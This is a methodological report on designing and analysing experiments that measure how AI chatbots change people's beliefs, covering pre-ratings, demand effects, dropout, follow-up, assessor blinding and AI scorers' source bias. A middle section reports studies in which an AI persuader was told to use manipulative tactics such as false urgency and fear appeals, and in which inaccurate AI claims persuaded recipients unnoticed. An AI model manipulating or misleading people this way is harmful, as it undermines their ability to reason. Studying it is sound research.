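The classic check is the four-group design that the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949. Only half of the participants in each arm give a rating before the conversation. The figures in this invented example are average ratings after the conversation.

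| | Also rated before | Rated only after |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 60 | 64 |
| Control conversation | 50 | 51 |
| Persuasion effect | 10 | 13 |

Asking people for a first rating reduced the persuasion effect by 3 points, perhaps because they stuck to the number they had already given. If the effect had instead been larger among people who gave a first rating, being asked for it might have made them more receptive to the arguments.

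The design needs a large sample. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, and each of the four groups has 500 people. The standard error of the persuasion effect is 0.95 points among people who gave a first rating and 1.58 among those who didn't, so the difference between the two effects has a standard error of √(0.95² + 1.58²) = 1.84. Even with 2,000 people, the study would detect a true difference of 3 points only about 37% of the time.

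Researchers like to ask twice because, by the same figures, they would need about 2.8 times as many people for an equally precise estimate without the first rating. According to *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found in 2021 that asking beforehand improved precision and did not bias the estimated effects. This is a good reason to keep the first rating in most studies, though a questionnaire is a weaker test for bias than a conversation in which someone has to defend her first answer.

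Costello and colleagues could not leave out the first rating, because they used it to decide who was eligible, but they did vary when participants gave it. Participants normally listed their evidence just before the first rating, which might have made them feel unusually certain. Some of the later fall would then be a return to their normal level of confidence. In one arm of the first experiment, participants gave the rating before listing their evidence. Their confidence fell by 10.3 points, close to the usual 10.9, and their first ratings were slightly higher than in the standard arm (82.5 compared with 80.5). The order of the questions therefore doesn't seem to have created the effect. Because everyone still gave a first rating, the comparison can't show whether giving one had any influence.

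### What the rating refers to

A person can reject a statement without giving up the belief behind it. For example, a participant's statement might read "The moon landings were faked, because the flag appears to wave where there is no air." After the AI explains that a rod held the flag out, she lowers her rating of the statement from 85 to 60, but she may still be just as sure that the landings were faked.

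To test whether people were only conceding a detail, Costello and colleagues had the model write some participants' statements without their evidence, as in "The moon landings were faked." If so, confidence in these broader statements should have fallen less than in the standard arm. It fell by 13.3 points. The interval for the difference between the arms runs from 1.6 points less change to 6.1 points more, so the original statements are unlikely to have exaggerated the effect by much.

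The AI's summary can also be wrong. Participants said whether it matched their view, and in the second experiment the researchers removed 88 people who said it did not. Any study that lets a model write its outcome question should run this check before the conversation, so that the arguments can't influence who stays in the sample.

Researchers should also check that recipients understood which side the persuader took. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 304 people rated a claim, read an AI's response to it, rated the claim again and said whether the AI had supported it. A surprising number of ratings moved away from the AI's position, often because the participant had misread that position. Without the last question, these misreadings would have looked like resistance to persuasion.

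Wu and colleagues also counted changes of side separately from changes in strength. Very confident AI messages shifted the strength of people's beliefs but led fewer of them to switch sides, so a study that reported only one measure could have reached a different conclusion. An average fall of 14.6 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 23.1% of people who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control arm.

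### Removing one feature at a time

The first experiment in *Just the Facts* had 1,290 people in eight arms. One arm used the standard procedure, and each of the other seven changed one feature of it.

| Arm | Average fall | Difference from the standard arm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 | |
| First rating given before listing evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| Statement written without the evidence | 13.3 | 2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
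| Participants told the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 | 0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| AI told to keep replies short | 13.8 | 2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

The differences come from a model that adjusts for first ratings, so they do not exactly match the gaps between the average falls.

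Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The AI in that arm still told people their theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other arms. Its instructions removed several things at once, including facts, cited sources and logical argument, so the experiment can't show which matters most.

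The other results are less conclusive than they look. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. The experiment would have detected a true 3-point reduction in the effect only about one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting a reduction that small would have required roughly 600 people in each variant arm instead of about 130, and about 1,500 in the standard arm instead of 333.

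This matters most for the arm that disclosed the AI's aim, because the UK experiment described earlier found that revealing a chatbot's purpose halved its effect. Costello and colleagues' interval just includes a halving, although they estimate a probability of at least 97% that the AI kept at least half of its effect when its aim was disclosed. The results may differ because the UK participants also learned that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal. People may also react differently to a warning when the AI can show that a claim is false than when it is arguing for a policy.

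In one arm of the second experiment, participants read a single message tailored to their theory instead of having a conversation. Their confidence fell by 11.8 points, about 79% of the full conversation's effect (58% to 101%). Researchers who want to hold the text fixed while they vary a label could therefore use single messages and still have a large effect to study.

### Demand effects

Researchers can test for demand effects by telling some participants the hypothesis. If participants want to please the researchers, those who know the hypothesis should show a larger effect.

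Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether knowing a study's hypothesis changes participants' answers. They used five published political science designs in online surveys with more than 12,000 participants. In one design, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and half of them read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. Mummolo and Peterson told some participants nothing about the purpose, gave others a hint and told the rest the hypothesis. In later surveys, they told different groups to expect opposite results, or offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Knowing the hypothesis did not increase the measured effects. The bonus sometimes did, but not on average across the experiments.

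But many participants did not take in the information, which weakens the null result. About 33% of participants who were not told the hypothesis could pick it from a list. Stating it outright raised this share by 14 percentage points in the rally experiment and by 19 in an experiment on partisan news. If only 19% of people learned anything new, averaging over all participants would shrink a demand effect among those people to about a fifth of its true size. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) reports a similar objection from a researcher named Sood, that participants show no demand effects because they are not paying attention.

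Inattention offers less protection against demand effects in a persuasion study, because recipients have to read and answer messages for ten minutes or more. Mummolo and Peterson also note that demand effects should in theory be weakest in automated surveys, because participants usually pick up cues from contact with a researcher. A chatbot that answers someone's objections is more like that contact than a questionnaire is. A persuader also makes the desired answer obvious, whereas participants in a typical survey experiment see one version of the material and have to work out what the other versions were.

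de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed creating a demand effect on purpose in order to find out how large an accidental one could be. About 19,000 online participants did 11 tasks from economics, such as sharing money with a stranger. The researchers told some people that they expected them to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. People's natural behaviour should lie between the two groups. This assumes that they comply with the request instead of defying it, and that any hint in the ordinary instructions is weaker than the explicit statement.

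The two groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When de Quidt and colleagues used a stronger version, telling one group "You will do us a favor" by giving more and the other by giving less, the difference grew to 0.6.

Researchers could apply the method to a persuasion study like the invented example at the start of this report, in which agreement rose by 12 points after a persuasive conversation and by 2 after a control conversation. Just before the final rating, some people in each arm would be told that the researchers expect large increases, and others that the researchers expect small ones.

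| | Told to expect large increases | Told to expect small increases |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 13 | 10 |
| Control conversation | 3 | 1 |

The lowest plausible persuasion effect is 10 − 3 = 7 points, found by subtracting the result for the most helpful people in the control arm from the result for the least helpful people in the persuasion arm. The highest, from the opposite combination, is 13 − 1 = 12 points. If the assumptions hold, demand effects account for at most 3 of the original 10 points.

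The second assumption is the doubtful one, because fifteen minutes of argument for one side may be a stronger hint than a single sentence from the researchers. The stronger wording is therefore safer, but it can produce very wide bounds. Final ratings in Costello and colleagues' standard arm had a standard deviation of 24.6 points, so 0.13 standard deviations is about 3 points and 0.6 is about 15, as much as the whole fall in their second experiment. Requests may not affect choices about money and effort in the same way as they affect attitudes, so we can't infer the size of demand effects in a conversation from either figure.

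In a later study, *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) put strong opposing pressure on the two sides of four well-known behavioural comparisons and found no evidence that it could eliminate or reverse the results. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude in their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. But persuasion researchers usually want to know the size of an effect, and experimenter demand could inflate it without changing its direction.

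For conversations, the arm without facts in *Just the Facts* provides more direct evidence. Its participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped for, because the AI told them their theory was false and tried to talk them out of it. Their confidence fell by only 3.8 points (1.4 to 6.3), and that fall includes any drift and any real effect of the stories. If the wish to please was equally strong in both arms, it probably explains no more than about a third of the 10.9-point fall in the standard arm. It may have been stronger in the standard arm, since good arguments give a polite person an excuse to change her answer. Even so, a persuader with the same aim and poor arguments is the closest a conversation can come to a placebo, and more studies should include one.

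### Recipients who leave before the end

Dropout biases a comparison when different kinds of people leave different arms. Someone who dislikes being contradicted may quit halfway through a persuasive conversation but finish a control conversation about cats. The people who remain in the persuasion arm will then be easier to persuade than those in the control arm.

In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 18 of 354 people (5.1%) left the full conversation before the final rating, compared with 5 of 208 (2.4%) in the control arm. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if everyone who left had kept their original belief, the persuasion effect fell from 13.1 to 12.5 points.

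Assuming no change is cautious but is not the worst case, because an annoyed participant might have become more convinced of her theory. If all 18 people who left the conversation had become 10 points more confident, the average fall in that arm would have been (336 × 14.6 − 18 × 10) / 354 = 13.3 points instead of 14.6. The difference is small because so few people were missing.

The Lee bounds that Hackenburg and colleagues used require no assumption about how much the missing people changed, but they do require that being in one arm rather than the other doesn't make some people more likely to leave and others less likely. Here the researchers would have to drop about six people from the control arm. Even if each of the six had changed by 50 points, dropping them would move the control average by only about 1.5 points. Both methods become much less informative when a quarter of one arm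 leaves, so it is more useful to prevent dropout than to correct for it.

### Answers with something at stake

People can also answer carelessly or say things they don't quite believe, because they lose nothing by giving an inaccurate rating. Mummolo and Peterson cite an experiment by Bullock and colleagues in which small payments for correct answers halved the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. Some people had evidently answered out of party loyalty. Researchers can't pay for accuracy when they ask for an opinion, such as one about immigration, because no answer is correct. They can instead ask the recipient to take an action that requires giving something up.

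Akbulut and colleagues gave their participants two such chances. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition and then donate part of a bonus of about $3 to an organisation that shared their final view. In the finance studies, they first divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a real bonus of about $1 on the strategy they had chosen. In the health studies, they could exchange some of the bonus for a trial of a supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were invented, but participants did not learn this until the debriefing and made their choices believing that the money was at stake.

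People's stated beliefs sometimes changed without a significant change in their actions. In the policy studies, talking to the AI changed beliefs and increased petition-signing more than the cards did, but it made no significant difference to donations. In finance, it affected both beliefs and willingness to stake the bonus. In health, it affected beliefs but did not significantly change either kind of action.

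A person's belief can sincerely change without changing how she spends money. She may come to support a policy and still not want to give money to a charity she has never heard of. The finance task is a better test of belief because the payoff appeared to depend on whether the chosen strategy would succeed. Researchers should look for tasks in which a person who really held the new belief would do better by acting on it.

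In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, 2,888 people talked to either Claude Opus 4.6, a neutral AI, or one of 18 professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They then chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, Claude increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). People who talked to Claude were 6.0 percentage points more likely to give anything, and those who gave also gave more.

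A small donation of real money is less likely than a rating to reflect only politeness, but it still might. The researchers provided the money and had just arranged a conversation in favour of the charity, so participants may have felt mean keeping 40 pence. Researchers could reduce this pressure by having a separate organisation offer the choice a week later, without mentioning the study.

### What remains after several months

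In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their recipients to answer again. In the three attitude experiments, 2,782 people did so, about seven in ten of the original recipients, usually ten months after the conversation. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. People in the AI and human arms were about equally likely to return.

| | Immediate effect on attitudes, 0–100 | Effect after 5 to 10 months |
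|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI's lead over the humans had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The effect on donations was no longer detectable: when the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the charity conversations, those who had talked with the AI donated 1.4 pence more than those who had talked with the canvassers (−2.2 to 5.0).

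Politeness does not easily explain the points that remained, because a recipient who was only being polite would have had to remember her answer ten months later and still care about it. The changes of belief that faded may also have been sincere, since people forget arguments and hear new ones.

The follow-up alone can't show how much of the immediate 12.9-point effect was sincere, because it measures only the sincere change that lasted. Suppose that the immediate effect consisted of S points of sincere change and a demand effect that had vanished by the follow-up. If people kept a fraction k of the sincere change, then k × S = 1.9. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on student fees, 57% of the chatbots' effect remained after five weeks. With k = 0.57, the sincere change would have been 1.9 / 0.57 = 3.3 points. But much more could fade in ten months than in five weeks. With k = 0.2, the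 sincere change would have been 9.5 points, and with k = 0.15, the whole original effect could have been sincere.

Several follow-up surveys would help distinguish forgetting from a demand effect. People usually forget gradually, but their wish to please should weaken sharply once the conversation is over, especially if a different organisation appears to run the next survey. If the measured change in belief dropped greatly within two days and then declined slowly, that would suggest the first rating included a demand effect.

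How long a change lasts also depends on the belief. Costello and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments the fall in conspiracy beliefs persisted without substantive change for two months. A person who learns why the flag seemed to wave has a specific reason not to return to her old view, and she may not meet many new arguments for it. People regularly meet competing arguments about national policy in the news. Effects on different outcomes can also fade at different rates within one study. In Chmel and colleagues' field experiment, effects on attitudes were clearest around the election, but people who had followed the progressive creators still gave more to liberal than to conservative causes in January.

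### A changed belief and a manipulated person

An experiment can establish that an AI changed a person's belief without showing that the AI manipulated them. A doctor who explains a test result also changes a patient's belief. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. By this definition, manipulation depends on how the persuader tries to influence someone, so it can occur even if the person's belief doesn't change.

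They therefore measured tactics and results separately. In one arm, they told the AI to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive or invent information. An AI scorer searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the AI's messages in the first arm and 8.8% in the second, but the two arms did not differ significantly in their effects on policy beliefs or actions.

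Individual tactics also had no consistent relation to success. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less belief change, while those that disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings tended to produce more. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for how many they tested. The AI may have used fear or guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

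People are poor judges of whether a persuader has treated them honestly. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with recipients' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A recipient could therefore change her mind because of a false statistic and sincerely report that she had learned something.

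To show that manipulation changed a belief, researchers need evidence about both the messages and their effect. They can check the messages for manipulative tactics such as false claims and pressure. To test whether these tactics affected beliefs, they can randomly assign recipients to an AI that uses them or to one that argues for the same position without them. If both AIs change beliefs equally, the tactics are still objectionable, but the experiment gives no reason to think they caused the change.

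## Blinding those who run, score and analyse the study

In most of the experiments described so far, recipients reported their beliefs by moving a slider on a screen. No one else had to record or interpret the answer, so an observer's expectations had little chance to distort it. Other outcomes leave more room for bias. An interviewer chooses the follow-up questions and decides what to write down. A scorer has to judge how strongly a free-text answer favours a policy, or whether a transcript shows that someone was persuaded.

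*Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviews 52 trials. In 26 of them, the researchers relied on questionnaires that patients filled in themselves, and in 18 they relied on ratings by a clinician or other assessor. All 18 teams that used assessors reported blinding them, but five did not explain how. The review treats two trials that collected their main outcome online as not needing blinded assessors. That is reasonable for the measurement itself, but someone still decides which online answers to discard, and knowing which arm a participant was in can influence that decision.

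### Blinded and unblinded assessors in the same trials

The best evidence on how much unblinded observers bias results comes from medicine. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed, in nearly the same set of patients. For each trial, the researchers calculated one odds ratio from the blinded assessments and another from the unblinded ones. This is the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a value below 1 favours the treatment.

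On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would typically find 0.80 × 0.64 = 0.51, which makes a modest treatment effect look strong.

The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than the blinded assessors in both groups, with 35% fewer among treated patients (421 instead of 649) and 18% fewer among controls (563 instead of 686). The treated groups had about 5% fewer failures than the control groups by the blinded counts and 25% fewer by the unblinded counts. These totals don't account for differences between the trials, but they show how an observer who is generous to everyone can still create an effect by being more generous to one group.

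A follow-up review covered outcomes on rating scales, which are closer to the measures in persuasion studies. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013) pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients. Unblinded assessors increased the estimated benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40), or 68%, which implies an increase from about 0.34 to about 0.57. If ratings of persuasion had a standard deviation of 25 points, the same bias would be nearly 6 points, about as large as the AI's lead over professional canvassers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

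### The comparison between trials

Other researchers have compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials that did not. The largest careful comparison is the MetaBLIND study, which Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) report in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. They used meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of similar treatments, and compared the blinded and unblinded trials within each one. The analysis of assessor blinding covered 397 trials from 46 meta-analyses, and about half of the trials had blinded assessors. The unblinded trials' odds ratios were on average 1.01 times the blinded trials' (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), so there was no sign that unblinded trials exaggerated treatment effects.

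One reason the two approaches could disagree is that trials that blind their assessors also differ from unblinded trials in other ways. In MetaBLIND, they had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment. Poor concealment should make the results of unblinded trials more favourable, so it can't easily explain why they weren't. But Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that unblinded trials may more often take a broad range of patients and let them follow the treatment as they please, which reduces the measured benefit and could hide the assessors' bias. Comparing a blinded and an unblinded assessor of the same patient avoids this problem.

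Errors in classifying the trials would also bias the result towards 1. Moustgaard and colleagues often had to infer from a trial's published report who was blinded, and blinding may have failed during some trials.

The outcomes and assessors differed too. Of the 21 trials with both kinds of assessor, 17 had outcomes that scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for subjectivity. In MetaBLIND, only 8 of the 46 meta-analyses fell in the most subjective of three categories. Subjectivity can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for those eight was 1.10 (0.75 to 1.63), which is very imprecise but in the opposite direction from the expected bias. Who did the assessing may matter more. In several of the rating-scale trials, the unblinded assessor was the doctor who had given the treatment and presumably hoped it had worked. A researcher who builds a chatbot and then reads its transcripts for signs of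 persuasion is in much the same position.

Later reviews have not settled the question. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined many such studies.

| Evidence on unblinded assessors, yes-or-no outcomes | What the researchers compared | Unblinded odds ratio divided by blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 21 trials | Assessors within the same trial | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
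| Pitre and colleagues, 83 trials | Assessors within the same trial | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues, 1,579 trials | Different trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues, 397 trials | Different trials | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

Pitre and colleagues rate the evidence from different trials as low certainty. Another review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, pooled four studies that compared different trials and found 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13), although it mixed subjective and objective outcomes. The intervals in all four rows of the table are compatible with an average exaggeration of the odds ratio by about 10%.

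Studies of side effects show why it matters who makes the judgement. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found that leaving assessors unblinded made no difference (ratio 1.00, 0.94 to 1.07). Leaving patients unblinded did make a difference when trials that recorded no harms were excluded (ratio 0.64, 0.42 to 0.97). Assessors often learn about side effects from the patient, whose account may already be biased. The same applies to a persuasion study in which recipients rate themselves.

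The average bias therefore remains uncertain, and the bias in any single study is even harder to predict. The ratios in the 21 trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average to correct an unblinded trial. But persuasion researchers don't need to settle the dispute before they adopt blinding, because most of their outcomes are text, which is far easier to assess blind than a surgical wound.

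### How a few borderline cases create an effect

In the medical trials, assessors could produce the bias by misjudging only a few patients, since reclassifying a median of 3% of the patients in a trial would have removed it. A hypothetical persuasion study shows how this happens.

Suppose 400 people talk to an AI and 400 to a human, and the two persuade equally well. A scorer reads an interview with each recipient and decides whether that person was persuaded. Most cases are clear, but 80 in each arm are ambiguous.

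| | AI persuader | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly persuaded | 100 | 100 |
| Clearly not persuaded | 220 | 220 |
| Borderline | 80 | 80 |
| Counted as persuaded by a blinded scorer | 100 + 40 = 140 (35%) | 100 + 40 = 140 (35%) |
| Counted as persuaded by a scorer who knows the arm | 100 + 60 = 160 (40%) | 100 + 20 = 120 (30%) |

The blinded scorer counts half of the borderline cases in each arm as persuaded. The unblinded scorer expects the AI to be more persuasive, so she counts three-quarters of the borderline cases in the AI arm as persuaded and only one-quarter in the human arm. She reports a 10-point lead for the AI, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 17, although the true difference is zero.

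A larger sample would make this worse, because the interval would narrow around the same false lead. Agreement between scorers would not reveal the problem either. The two scorers disagree about only 40 of the 800 people, so they agree on 95%. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

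Each scorer counts 35% of recipients as persuaded, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.545) / 0.455 = 0.89. Most readers would consider that excellent. But two scorers with the same expectation could be wrong even if they agreed perfectly.

### Keeping the arm from the persuader and the staff

A persuader has to be told which side to argue for, but in an experiment that varies the source label, it needs only the topic, the position and the recipient's messages. The UK disclosure experiment described earlier gave its chatbot nothing else, because it never sent the arm to the chatbot's server. Researchers who copy this design should check that the arm doesn't leak in less obvious ways, such as through an arm name in the session's identifier or a prompt template that includes the label. The recipient may also reveal the label with a remark like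 "for a bot, you're quite rude". Deleting such remarks would change the conversation, so it is better to count them in each arm and report the counts.

Human persuaders are harder to keep blind than AI models. Software can hide the label from them, but over dozens of conversations they may notice that some recipients are unusually suspicious and work out why. An AI model can start each conversation with no record of the others.

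Surgeons have a similar problem, since they can't operate without knowing which procedure they are performing. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes a trial in which the surgeon inserted a catheter and a technician then delivered radiofrequency energy or not, depending on the patient's assigned group. In other trials, the manufacturer prepared a device that either contained an implant or was empty. Similarly, in a persuasion study, a person could chat with the recipient and ask for her reasons, and software could then show her either a persuasive or a neutral message without the person knowing which. This tests a prepared message rather than a full conversation, so it suits only some questions. The persuader can't be blind when its instructions are the treatment, as in the comparison by Akbulut and colleagues of an AI told to manipulate with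 one told not to.

Software should run as much of the session as possible. Staff who answer recipients' emails should see a participant number but not the participant's arm. The follow-up interviewer should be someone who took no part in the conversations and has not read them. In one of the psychological trials, the assessors were not blinded because they belonged to the clinical team, and a small research group can easily have the same problem. The interviewer should read fixed questions and begin by asking the recipient not to mention who or what the partner was. If the recipient reveals it anyway, the interviewer should record when, so that the researchers can check whether the results depend on those interviews.

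### Preparing texts for the scorers

Texts that recipients write alone are the easiest to blind. Researchers can ask "What do you think about this policy, and why?" before and after the conversation, and have scorers rate each answer's support for the policy from 0 to 100. The scorers never need to see the conversation. Software should strip names, dates and times, and replace phrases such as "the chatbot told me" with "my partner told me" in every arm.

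Scorers have to judge some outcomes from the transcript. If they are judging the recipient, researchers should remove the persuader's messages, whose length and style may identify an AI. But the scorer then can't tell whether a recipient who replies "fair point, I hadn't thought of that" is conceding the main issue or a detail. Researchers can replace each removed message with a short description in a fixed form, such as "partner gives a reason about cost". Someone other than the scorers should write these descriptions, and a second person should check that their tone doesn't differ between the arms.

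Scorers need to see the messages if they are judging the persuader, for instance by looking for false claims. Researchers can still split the messages into separate claims and have each one scored alone, which hides the length of the original message and some of its style. The same problem arises in experiments on debates between AI models, where removing such identifying marks is called anonymisation.

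Hróbjartsson and colleagues prepared texts in this way for the members of their own team who rated how subjective each trial's outcome was. Knowing the results might have swayed these raters, so the researchers first blanked out every table, graph and passage that compared the two kinds of assessor. They report no accidental unmasking.

Scorers also should not know which of a recipient's two answers came first, because a person who expects a change will tend to find one. Researchers can mix all recipients' answers together, have scorers rate each one separately, and calculate the changes afterwards. If support really rises by 10 points in the persuasion arm and 2 in the control arm, a scorer who adds 3 points to every later answer will report rises of 13 and 5. Hiding the order prevents this error, which overstates both rises but leaves the persuasion effect at 8 points. If she adds the 3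 points only in the persuasion arm, the effect grows to 11, which is why scorers should not know the arm either. Words such as "now" and "still" can reveal the order, so researchers should ask recipients to write each answer for a reader who has not seen the other.

### Checking the scorers

At least two scorers should rate each text independently. Their agreement shows how much of the variation in ratings is noise, but they may agree because they share a bias, as in the invented example. If two blinded scorers' ratings correlate at 0.67, the average of their ratings would correlate at 0.80 with the average from another such pair (2 × 0.67 / 1.67). Researchers should report agreement separately for each arm, because a difference between arms would be a warning sign in any study. In the medical trials, blinded and unblinded assessors disagreed about a median of 28% of treated patients but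 only 16% of controls.

Some teams blind the scoring of only a small sample of cases and use the result as evidence that the rest were scored fairly. Hróbjartsson and colleagues recommend against this because the sample is too small to show that. If misjudging 3% of cases can create the bias, a check on 100 texts would have to detect about three misjudgments.

Researchers should also ask scorers to guess each recipient's arm, once their ratings are final. The blinding indices introduced earlier also apply to scorers, as does Sackett's objection. A scorer who thinks AIs are persuasive may guess "AI" whenever a recipient has changed their mind, and that guess will often be right if the AI really is more persuasive.

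Answers that recipients wrote before meeting the persuader can be used to check for leaks, because random assignment makes these answers similar across arms. If people can guess the arm from them more often than chance allows, something in the preparation must have revealed it, such as a file name or the order of the texts. With 200 early answers split equally between two arms, about 43% to 57% of guesses should be right by chance. If the result is well above that range, the researchers should find the leak before anyone scores the main data. Guesses about the later answers then show how much the content itself reveals about the arm.

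### Analysing the data under coded names

Analysts can favour one arm when they decide which recipients paid too little attention, what to do about missing answers and which starting characteristics to adjust for. With four independent ways of analysing the data, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. In practice the analyses overlap, so the increase is usually smaller, but an analyst who knows which arm is which can still pick a favourable analysis without meaning to. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no statistical technique can reliably correct for this kind of bias.

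The usual protection is to rename the arms A and B and give the key to someone else. In a persuasion study, the analyst will often see through the code, since an arm whose members moved by 12 points is unlikely to be the one that talked about gardening. Long messages and fast replies would similarly identify an AI. The person with the key can prevent this in a few steps:

1. Remove the transcripts, message lengths and timings from the analyst's file.
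2. Shuffle the arm codes at random among the recipients, so that any difference between the arms is due to chance.
3. Let the analyst write the complete analysis on the shuffled file, including every exclusion rule.
4. Store a dated copy of the code where nobody can alter it.
5. Restore the true codes and run the analysis once.

The analyst can still correct a mistake later, but the report should give the results with and without the correction. Shuffling hides real problems such as unequal dropout, so the person with the key should check for these separately and decide in advance what would justify a change of plan.

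Coded names also force the analyst to apply the same exclusions to every arm. Ballot and colleagues dropped doubters from the human-label arm alone. An analyst who knew the arms only as A and B would have had to ask which was which before doing that.

### AI models as scorers

An AI model can score thousands of texts, and researchers control exactly what it receives. They can give it each text in a new session, so the model has no memory of the others, and leave the hypothesis out of the prompt. But if the prompt names the author, the name can change the score.

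*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) measured this effect in four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 social and political topics, for a total of 4,800. All four models then rated their agreement with every statement, from 0% to 100%, under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author. The others attributed the same statement to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models.

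When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and judge. The table shows how many percentage points these averages changed when an author was named.

| Judge | Text credited to a language model, all topics | Text credited to a person from China, international politics |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −0.85 | −4.51 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −0.53 | −24.43 |
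| Grok 2 | −0.34 | −14.22 |
| o3-mini | +0.60 | −2.64 |

Some single ratings changed much more than the averages. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when told that "a person" had written it and 0% when told that the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale think such changes arise because the models judge a text partly by whether it fits the views they associate with its author, rather than from hostility to the group.

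In a persuasion study, the small effects in the first column could distort the result more than the large ones in the second. Random assignment spreads recipients' nationalities about evenly across the arms, so a bias against one nationality mostly adds noise. But the persuader's identity differs between the arms by design, so a scorer's reaction to it becomes part of the measured difference. A bias of 0.85 points would hardly affect a 6-point lead, but it is nearly as large as the 1.04-point label effect that Gallegos and colleagues estimated. These figures are only a rough guide, because the models rated their agreement with a statement, not whether a recipient had changed her mind, and all four models are more than a year old.

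Researchers should therefore test the scorer they plan to use. A press notice about the study, published on the news service idw, recommends running the same task with and without the source, comparing a second model, giving the model fixed criteria and having a person review the results. The first suggestion is the most useful because it repeats the experiment on the researchers' own texts. A second model helps only if its biases differ from the first one's, and all four models in the experiment lowered their ratings for Chinese authors.

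The human review should use blinded scorers and report its results by arm. Suppose the AI scorer rates recipients 4 points higher than blinded humans do in the AI-persuader arm, but only 1 point higher in the human-persuader arm. The AI scorer would then inflate the AI persuader's lead by 3 points. If the gap were 4 points in both arms, it would cancel out.

### Do models favour their own text?

If the same model is both persuader and scorer, it may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Removing the author's name does not prevent this, because the resemblance is in the writing. Germani and Spitale's unlabelled condition provides some evidence of this preference. Mistral and o3-mini agreed slightly more with their own statements than with those of other models, though Grok 2 showed almost no difference overall.

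A model's high score for its own text doesn't prove favouritism, since the text may be better or less controversial. Comparing two models' ratings of each other's work helps separate these explanations. The average ratings for text on the structure of healthcare systems, for example, were as follows.

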